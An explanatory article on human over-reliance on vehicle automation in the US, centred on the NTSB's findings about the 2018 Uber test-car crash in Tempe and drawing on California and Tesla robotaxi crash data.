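# Over-Reliance on Automation in US Self-Driving Trials and Driver-Assistance Crashes

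## What does the human do in a car that drives itself?

Over-reliance on automation in driving means leaving more to an automated system than it can safely handle. The problem arises in cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves but still need a person to watch the road and step in. In the United States, that person is either an employee paid to sit in a test vehicle while a company develops cars meant to drive with nobody at the wheel, or an owner supervising driver-assistance features in their own car. People in both groups have stopped watching the road, and some were in fatal crashes as a result.

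Owners far outnumber test staff. Of the 2023 model-year vehicles from nine carmakers that account for 80 percent of the US passenger fleet, 54 percent could keep themselves centred in a lane, which is the steering half of partial automation. This figure, which excludes Tesla, comes from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report on two 2024 Ford crashes by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator.

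### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and US regulators use the same scale. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature helps with steering or speed, but not both at once. Level 2, or partial automation, handles both together in some circumstances, but the driver must stay fully engaged throughout. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, and engineers call it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system can prompt the person to take back control, so the person must be ready. A Level 4 system needs nobody on standby as long as it stays within its operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions its makers built it for. Level 5 has no such limits. The descriptions of Levels 1 to 5 follow the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*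 (2025), a crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

A prototype's level describes what its developer is aiming for and is a poor guide to how well the car drives today. NHTSA counts a prototype as an ADS if the finished version is meant to work as one, whether or not a safety operator is on board. A safety operator is someone the company pays to sit in a test vehicle, watch the system and take over when needed. A test car can therefore be labeled Level 4 even on a street where it would hit something without human help. The safety operator's job is much closer to a Level 2 driver's than to a Level 4 passenger's.

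Product names can also confuse the public about how much the car does. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) listed Nissan's ProPilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot as examples. All three were Level 2 products.

### The parts of a Level 2 system

A Level 2 system combines two simpler features. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from traffic ahead. Lane centring steers the car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Ford sells its combination of the two as BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways.

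Most such cars also have two emergency features. Forward collision warning flashes a message and sounds a chime when the sensors detect a hazard ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes if the driver has not reacted enough, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. An unnecessary emergency stop is more dangerous than an unnecessary chime, so AEB needs stronger evidence of a hazard. On the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the model in both crashes the NTSB examined, AEB used combined camera and radar data, while radar alone could trigger a warning about a moving object.

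All of these features have gaps, some of them deliberate. Above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it designed the system this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned that the feature was not a collision-avoidance system but did not mention this limit. A driver who has felt the car slow behind moving traffic hundreds of times has little reason to expect that it will not slow for a stationary car.

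Because the driver has to cover such gaps, carmakers add a driver monitoring system. There are two main kinds. One uses a sensor in the steering column to measure torque, the small turning force that a hand puts on the wheel. When BlueCruise runs in its hands-on mode, it shows a first visual warning after 15 seconds without torque. The other kind uses a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. Ford's alerts the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. Sumwalt thought torque was a misleading measure, since driving is mostly a visual task and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. A camera comes closer to measuring attention, though a driver can face the road and think about something else.

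### Paid operators and paying customers

The safety operator and the Level 2 customer do the same kind of work. Each has to watch both the road and the automation, notice when the automation is failing, and take over in time. The NTSB says the Level 2 driver's main role has shifted to monitoring the automation and always being prepared to take control when it misses a hazard, which would describe a safety operator equally well. Neither can count on a warning, because a system that has not detected a stopped car cannot alert anyone to it. Sumwalt told the senators that drivers monitor automation poorly and do not perform well on tasks that require passive vigilance.

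Safety operators and customers supervise automation under quite different conditions. A safety operator is employed to catch the failures of an unfinished system, and her employer can select and train her for that job. Companies don't necessarily do this well, and in 2019 Sumwalt complained that federal guidance gave developers too little instruction on training their operators. A customer has bought a finished product, often for comfort on long drives, and has an ordinary driving licence and whatever he has learned from the manual. Ford's manual states the main point clearly: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times."

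Test operators also have an employer, which can ban phones, check cabin recordings and take an inattentive operator off the road. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight of her among the contributing factors, as Sumwalt reported. A private owner has no supervisor, and the closest substitute is the car's driver monitoring system. Much of the argument about Level 2 cars is therefore about how well that system's sensor works, whereas the argument about trials tends to be about the company's conduct.

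The law also treats the two settings differently. Traditionally, NHTSA oversees vehicles and the states oversee drivers. This division works for a customer in a Level 2 car, who remains the driver and is responsible, but it works poorly for a test car because, as Sumwalt pointed out, it may be unclear whether the computer, the human or both together control the vehicle. In November 2019, 29 states had some policy on ADS testing, though Arizona's imposed very little, and the other 21 had no regulations. After Tempe, the NTSB wanted states to make developers apply for permission to test and include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. A national performance standard for automated vehicles is still being developed. In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to develop one, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

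These differences limit how far evidence from one setting applies to the other. If an employee stops watching despite her training and wage, that is a bad sign for untrained customers. A customer's lapse is weaker evidence about trials, because a company can control its staff in ways that a carmaker cannot control a private owner.

### Distraction, over-reliance, complacency and misuse

Accounts of these crashes often group several human failings together. In the Philadelphia crash, one of the two Ford cases, the NTSB attributed the driver's failure to respond to the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction "stemming from overreliance on and misuse of" the car's automation. A driver can show one of these failings without the others.

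Distraction is attention to something other than driving. A father who turns around to a crying child would be just as distracted in a car with no automation or with automation he did not trust.

Over-reliance means depending on the automation more than its abilities warrant. For example, a driver might see a stopped truck ahead and wait for the car to brake because it has always braked before. She is paying attention, but she overestimates what the car can do.

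Automation complacency means monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. For example, a commuter might check the road constantly during his first week with lane centring, but only glance up now and then after a year of uneventful trips. This can happen without a phone or passenger distracting him. Complacency and over-reliance tend to occur together, and the NTSB often mentions them together, but complacency refers to how closely someone watches and over-reliance to how much that person leaves to the machine.

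Misuse means using a system outside its stated conditions or instructions. Tesla told owners that Autopilot was for highways with a centre divider and no cross traffic, but the software let drivers switch it on wherever the lane markings were good enough, as Sumwalt told the Senate committee. A driver who uses it on a road with cross traffic is misusing it, even if he is alert and has his hands on the wheel.

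The NTSB uses the term more loosely. It defines over-reliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or using it in situations it wasn't designed for. The second part includes much of what others call misuse, so when the Board reports over-reliance, it is worth checking which behaviour it means.

Distraction leaves evidence, such as gaze data or a phone in a photograph, but over-reliance is partly a state of mind, so investigators have to infer it. In the other Ford crash, in San Antonio, the NTSB inferred it from the driver's very short glances at the road, from earlier alerts for looking away, and from signs that he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. The inference is reasonable but hardly proof. People look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, and the case for over-reliance assumes that this driver would have looked up sooner, or for longer,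 if he had been steering himself.

### Who investigates and who regulates

Much of the evidence comes from two federal agencies with similar initials but different powers. The NTSB is an independent agency, and Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, including on roads. For each case, it recommends changes and determines a probable cause, which is its formal finding on why the crash happened and does not assign legal liability. It does not write rules or certify vehicles, so recipients can decline its recommendations.

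NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation and has legal powers that the NTSB lacks. It sets federal safety standards for vehicles, investigates possible defects, and can seek a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. A standard it issued in May 2024 requires AEB on new light vehicles, in most cases from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness. The NTSB noted that no such requirement applied to the two Fords.

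The NTSB and NHTSA have disagreed about how early to act. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers limit Level 2 systems to the conditions those systems were built for. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so and would use its authority if a defect trend appeared. Sumwalt called this reactive position misguided.

To help NHTSA spot such trends, its Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since 2021. The order covers crashes in which the automation was running at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Under the version in force since June 2025, a company must report within five days of learning that, in such a crash on a public road, someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other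 person outside a car was hit. For an ADS, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing. Before June 2025 this was also true for Level 2 cars, so counts from before and after the change are not exactly comparable. Companies must also send monthly reports of many lesser ADS crashes, such as those where they expect the damage to exceed $1,000. A company that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

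The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA is planning a rule to make it permanent. One commenter urged the agency to drop Level 2 cars from the order. NHTSA refused, explaining in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It defended the heavier duties on ADS companies by noting that an ADS does the whole driving task without a driver's involvement.

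NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, and the reports have to be read with that purpose in mind. NHTSA cautions that some published totals exceed the number of crashes because several companies may report the same crash with different details. More importantly, companies must report a crash because the automation was on, whatever the driver was doing, so the database includes attentive drivers who were hit from behind as well as drivers who were asleep.

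## What happened in the fatal Uber test in Tempe?

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Fortune (2018) reported that the death was apparently the first involving a self-driving vehicle. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account, and draws on the car's sensor logs, in-car video of the operator, and records from the streaming services on the operator's phone.

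The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. Uber was aiming for Level 4 on routes it had mapped in advance. That night, Vasquez was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The median had signs telling pedestrians not to cross there, but it also had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway. Herzberg's blood contained methamphetamine at a level that, in the NTSB's view, strongly indicated impairment.

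### The last six seconds

Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and used the class to assign the object a goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was assigned the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. Objects classed as "other" were assigned no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

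Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as if it had just appeared. By default, it also did not account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The table gives the main entries from the log.

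| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
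| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet away. She was walking from the car's left to its right, towards its lane. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it treated her as stationary again. If the classification held long enough for the software to build up a little history, it predicted that she would travel up the neighbouring lane like a car or a cyclist. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg already partly in its lane, the car planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

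Uber had programmed the car's software to hold back its braking for one second in an emergency, a delay the company called "action suppression". Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 0.71 g (71 percent of the acceleration due to gravity) or for braking force that built up faster than a set rate. During the delay, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no alert when the delay began. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

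According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the car would then brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Herzberg's case was the second kind. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The car had slowed slightly before the alert, mostly for a planned right turn at the next junction.

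Removing the one-second pause, the most notorious detail of the crash, would probably not have prevented the collision on its own. When the software registered the emergency, the car had roughly 73 feet left. Stopping in that distance from 43 mph takes a deceleration of about 0.85 g, even if the brakes reach full force instantly. Tempe police found that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road, but Uber's limit was 0.71 g. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, and at that rate the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g. The more serious failure was that the software had not determined in the previous four seconds that Herzberg was crossing the road. When Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, the system recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

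### What the operator was doing

The camera facing Vasquez recorded where she looked. The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34 percent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg.

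In about the final three minutes, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. She last looked down about six seconds before impact, slightly before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked back at the road about one second before the collision.

The streaming provider's records show that her account played a television program continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. Tempe police identified the program as "The Voice", according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

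Vasquez, however, told NTSB investigators that she had put her own phone in her purse before setting off and that the company phone was on the passenger seat. She said that just before the crash she had been using the tablet Uber had mounted on the dashboard for operators to log unusual events. The data contradict most of this. Video from about 15 minutes before the drive shows her taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the console. The tablet's log shows no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash, and the tablet displayed nothing in that time that needed a response.

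In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green gives another version of Vasquez's account, in which she said she was communicating with Uber's base through Slack, a workplace messaging app, as part of her job. Green, who writes about human error in accidents and has worked as an expert witness, is a severe critic of the official investigations. The tablet's log does not rule out this version, since Slack could have been running on a phone. But by her own account the company phone was on the passenger seat, which does not fit well with her repeated looks towards the bottom of the console. The phone was out of the camera's view, so no recording shows what was on its screen. The streaming records establish that the show was playing, and the gaze data make it very likely that she was watching it.

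A little over 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She then logged the event and switched the automation back on. But when the system failed to identify what was in front of it just before the crash, it gave no useful warning, and an operator who was waiting for one would have had almost no time to react.

### Could an attentive operator have stopped?

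A car travelling at 45 mph covers 66 feet per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 99 feet before braking begins. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 0.7 g this is just under 97 feet, so the car needs about 195 feet to stop.

The radar detected Herzberg at 350 feet, which left a wide margin for stopping, but a human driver might not have noticed her that early because the car was still finishing a long bend. The NTSB accepted that drivers in a bend do not usually look far outside their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the point of impact, when Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left. A driver who began reacting then would have stopped with about 48 feet to spare, or roughly seven tenths of a second at 45 mph. The driver could therefore have taken up to 2.2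 seconds from the start of the straight to notice her and begin braking, and still have stopped in time.

The NTSB's own calculation assumed harder braking, at 0.92 g, which would have stopped the car from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. It concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the stopping time from the time left before impact. This is stricter than necessary, because a car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed in the same time. A calculation based on distance gives the driver about 2.7 seconds from the start of the straight to brake fully.

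Even late braking would have helped. A driver who began braking at 0.7 g as late as 2.5 seconds after entering the straight would have reached the point of impact at about 20 mph, around half the actual speed. Herzberg was moving, so slowing the car would also have given her more time to get clear.

It is harder to establish how soon a driver would have noticed her. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably more than the dashcam had recorded. In the footage, she first becomes visible about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothing who stood with a bicycle at various points along Herzberg's likely path. The officer at the wheel could see her colleague from 637 feet away. The test showed that a person was visible there, but it is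 a generous measure of what a driver would have noticed, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for a pedestrian.

When Vasquez looked up, the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg and would have covered that distance before an ordinary driver could begin to brake.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with forward collision warning and AEB that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off when Uber's system took over. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Uber fixed both problems before it resumed testing in December 2018.

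Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no reaction from the driver, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

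This result calls for caution because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Its pedestrian system was also designed for speeds of up to 43 mph, and the test car was going very slightly faster than that when the brakes would have come on. But a separate test supports the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the standard Volvo might have prevented the crash or at least reduced its severity. It also found that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it had replaced.

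Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two employees to one. When Vasquez began training in 2017, one employee sat behind the wheel and watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one operator. It said the new dashboard tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October.

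The NTSB thought that the second employee had in practice supervised the operator, although that had not been the employee's main purpose. A second person could spot hazards, and their presence reminded the operator of her duties. It seems unlikely that Vasquez would have watched television for 39 minutes with a colleague sitting next to her. Removing the second employee also gave the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

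The remaining safeguard was the camera facing the operator. Its recordings could have revealed the phone use if anyone had regularly watched them, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely did. Uber said that managers made random spot checks, but it could not document how often and acknowledged that most checks followed a report of a possible violation. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

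Uber made few checks on its operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 who had broken its phone policy, which should have worried it. This number is a poor measure of how common the behaviour was, because the company mostly looked at people already under suspicion and may have missed others. Still, Uber knew about the problem months before the crash. Its disciplinary policy treated phone use at the wheel as a critical offence that led to dismissal, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and gave the other nine more training.

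Vasquez's record would not have raised concern. Uber had never disciplined her, and it gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, when she began working alone. The award criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required checking whether she was watching the road.

The operator had also been trained. Uber's course for operators lasted at least three weeks and included a closed track where motorised dummies stepped out in front of the car. Operators learned to look out for jaywalkers, and several told investigators that they routinely met them while testing. Uber's software was not designed to expect jaywalkers, so the company relied on the operator to watch for them, but it did little to make sure that she was doing so.

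### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment, inexperience and mechanical faults. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip.

It then listed five contributing factors, three of which concerned Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. The NTSB traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture (the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation handles risk). Uber's testing group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The other two factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired and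 the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

The report's analysis of the operator gives Uber's role more weight than the probable cause statement does. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so more reliable automation can make its supervisor less effective. It states that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It calls Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and finds that Uber neither adequately recognised this risk nor developed effective countermeasures. But it also describes her 26.5-second look as deliberate visual distraction and a failure to do her primary job.

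Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement attached to the report. He attributed Vasquez's behavior to automation complacency, explaining that she had made the same trip 73 times successfully. He wrote that Uber had also shown automation complacency by deciding that it no longer needed a second person because everything was going so well.

### Green's objection

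Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but thinks the agency's conclusion contradicts it. If people inevitably stop paying close attention to a machine that nearly always works, he argues, then Vasquez did what almost anyone would have done after 72 uneventful laps (by his reading, the crash happened on the 73rd). Uber put her in that position, had far more time and money than she did to prevent the crash, and made matters worse by removing her colleague. Green therefore considers Uber's failure to guard against complacency a major cause. He says the same of Herzberg's decision to walk into the path of an oncoming car, which she could have seen more easily than its operator could see her.

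Green attributes the NTSB's conclusion partly to an old convention in accident investigation, which treats the event closest in time to the crash as the probable cause and everything earlier as a contributing factor. This tends to single out whoever was at the controls. Green cites a review by Holden (2009) of 27 NTSB investigations, 26 of which named a human as the cause. He also finds that the NTSB applied the convention unevenly in this case. Herzberg's crossing and the software's errors were just as close in time to the impact, but the NTSB listed her crossing as a contributing factor and did not mention the software's errors in its statement of cause.

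Green is right about the wording, but the omission is less serious than he suggests. In its formal findings, the NTSB says that Uber did not adequately manage the risk created by the software's inability to classify Herzberg or predict her path, and it criticises the restrictions on emergency braking. A lapse can also be both predictable and a cause of the crash. The NTSB says that it does not assign fault or blame, and its list of contributing factors includes Uber's lack of measures against complacency. Green's best reply is that few readers will get that far, and most will remember that the NTSB named the operator.

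He also objects that "automation complacency" explains nothing, because investigators infer the mental state from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. But the gaze data show half an hour of inattention that began long before anything went wrong, so the evidence that she was not monitoring the car does not depend on the outcome. The reason for her inattention is still an inference. Dozens of uneventful laps may plausibly have taught her to trust the car, but nobody measured her trust.

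The word "inevitable" is too strong. Research on vigilance gives good reason to expect an operator's attention to drift during a monotonous lap. But Vasquez put her phone in the console before the drive, and the show was playing before the car reached a public road, so she seems to have chosen to watch it in advance rather than gradually lost attention. Green can reply that earlier laps had made the choice feel safe, and the 18 operators whom Uber caught suggest that she was not uniquely careless. This is a strong argument that Uber should have expected and prevented phone use, but it does not show that every operator in her seat would have streamed television.

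Green's boldest claim is that the operator's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". He argues that very few people supervising a reliable automated car would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road. The light was poor, her clothes and bicycle were dark, she approached from the side in an unlikely place, and long periods of passive monitoring slow people's reactions. These are good reasons to think an attentive operator might not have stopped in time. But the claim that attention would have made no difference is hard to reconcile with Volvo's simulation. In most variations, the car avoided the collision by braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, some 2.5 seconds after it had reached the straight. An operator who braked as hard at the same moment would have had a similar chance, and even a later response could have reduced the force of the impact.

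### The criminal case

Tempe police called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had previously worked with Uber, so an outside prosecutor, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk, decided whether to charge the company. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) explained this conflict, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Her office gave no other reasons for clearing Uber, according to Jones Day.

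Polk made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. Those findings might not have changed her decision, since a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime. But she did not explain it, so we cannot tell how she weighed the missing second operator or the unwatched video.

Uber also avoided a civil trial. It had settled with Herzberg's family by 29 March 2018, eleven days after the crash. Fortune pointed out that the settlement removed the chance for a court to set a precedent on liability for autonomous cars.

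Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony. newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023) reports that she could have faced up to eight years in prison if convicted. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Judge David Garbarino of the Maricopa County Superior Court accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Under the agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation, according to ABC15.

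Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the argument over whether an attentive operator could have avoided hitting Herzberg, or decided how much of the responsibility belonged to Uber, which had left her to watch the car alone.

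## How often did the human supervisor fail in other trials?

In the year and a half before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and few of them look like failures by the safety operator. According to company records that the NTSB summarised, another vehicle hit the test car in 33 cases, 25 times from behind and eight times in a sideswipe. In two more, a pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. Uber's car struck something in the remaining two. In one, it hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that stuck out into its path. In the other, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car.

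The operator who hit the parked car was evidently watching the road and may have avoided a head-on collision. The bollard crash is more likely to have involved a lapse, since someone looking ahead could perhaps have steered around the bollard. But the NTSB describes that crash in one sentence and does not mention the operator.

Uber's operators could have been inattentive often and still had few crashes, provided that the car seldom made serious mistakes. A lapse usually leads to a crash only if the automation makes a dangerous mistake while the operator is looking away. The Tempe operator's longest look down, on her first lap that night, had no consequences. Uber told its operators to sit with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, yet during roughly the same period its cabin videos showed 18 of them breaking its phone policy.

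### California's collision reports

California has a much larger record because it requires companies testing automated vehicles to report their collisions, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes the reports. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) covers 168 crashes from 2014 to 2019. In each, the car drove itself until the collision or until a disengagement, when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. Rear-end collisions made up 62 percent of the crashes and sideswipes 21 percent. Only 2 percent involved no other road user. Almost all the crashes happened in San Francisco, Mountain View and Palo Alto, where companies did most of their testing, so the sample is weak evidence about highways.

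Goodall (2021), a transportation researcher in Virginia, found that another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 73 percent of crashes in autonomous mode. Rear-end collisions make up about a third of all US collisions. Ordinary drivers sometimes hit the car in front, but test cars were the ones hit in the great majority of their rear-end collisions.

An operator can do little to avoid being hit from behind, because she would have to notice the car closing in and have somewhere to go. Figures from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, support this. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists both actual collisions and simulated ones, in which Waymo modelled what would have happened if an operator who intervened had left the car alone. It lists fourteen actual and two simulated rear-end collisions, and in all but one of the sixteen another vehicle hit the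 back of the Waymo. One of the fourteen cars had no operator in the driver's seat, so by this estimate operators prevented two rear-end collisions and failed to prevent at most thirteen. In eight of the actual cases, the Waymo was standing still or slowing gradually for traffic or a signal.

Test cars may help cause some of these collisions by braking where other drivers don't expect it. That would suggest a problem with the software, but an operator has almost no time to override an unexpected stop. We can therefore learn very little from most of California's crashes about whether operators were supervising properly.

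These analyses do not provide a rate of operator inattention either. The companies write the reports and have little reason to disclose that an employee was looking at a phone. In Tempe, the evidence came from cabin video and streaming records, which police and federal investigators examined because someone had died. A similar investigation is unlikely after a minor collision.

### Crashes just after a takeover

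The crash reports contain more evidence of takeovers than of inattention. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examines 145 San Francisco crashes between December 2019 and November 2022. In 26 of them, or 18 percent, the automation had disengaged right before the crash and the car was in manual mode at impact. *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020) identifies transitions to manual control as one of the main themes in the written accounts in the California reports. It uses topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. The paper recommends more research on driver-initiated takeovers and on "silent failures", in which the automation goes wrong without warning.

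Pokorny and Høye studied California's collision reports from 2021 and the first half of 2022. Collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, happened mostly in manual mode, often right after a disengagement. Single-vehicle collisions also happened mostly in manual mode. Reports in which the test car seemed to be at fault were less common when it was driving itself.

Operators often take control because they have seen a hazard, so the seconds after a takeover are unusually dangerous however skilled the operator is. That danger could explain these findings even if operators take over competently. For example, if a cyclist swerves and the operator grabs the wheel but the car still hits the cyclist, the crash happens in manual mode, though the car might have hit him in autonomous mode too. Pokorny and Høye also found that when the test car collided with another vehicle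 after a disengagement, the other vehicle was frequently at fault.

An investigator can't judge whether a takeover was a mistake without knowing what the car would have done otherwise. In Uber's collision with the parked car, the takeover was a failure if the automation would have stopped safely in its lane, but a success if it would have driven on into the oncoming vehicle. Investigators can't determine which from an entry recording that the system disengaged just before impact.

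The 18 percent figure is also a poor measure of missed takeovers. If an operator never touches the controls, the crash falls in the other 82 percent, along with rear-end collisions that nobody could have prevented. A crash may count as following a disengagement even if the operator reacted too late to prevent it. The Tempe operator disengaged the system by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, so even that crash could appear in such a dataset as one that followed a takeover.

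Researchers can easily assume that safety drivers are attentive instead of measuring whether they are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* suggests that an attentive safety driver, working with the technology, would help to limit impacts and avoid injuries. This is plausible, but the collision reports do not establish that the drivers were attentive.

### Tesla's safety monitors in Austin

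Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee it called a safety monitor in each car. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* reported that Tesla moved the monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat. The passenger seat has no steering wheel or pedals, so even a vigilant monitor may have fewer ways to intervene than Uber's operator had.

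For most of a year, Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes from the public as confidential business information. In February 2026, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* could report little more than the number of crashes, the injuries and the kinds of object the cars had hit. Tesla then refiled its reports without the redactions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reviewed the accounts, which cover July 2025 to March 2026. A monitor was on board in all 17 crashes. Two people suffered minor injuries, including a monitor who sought medical evaluation after an SUV rear-ended the car.

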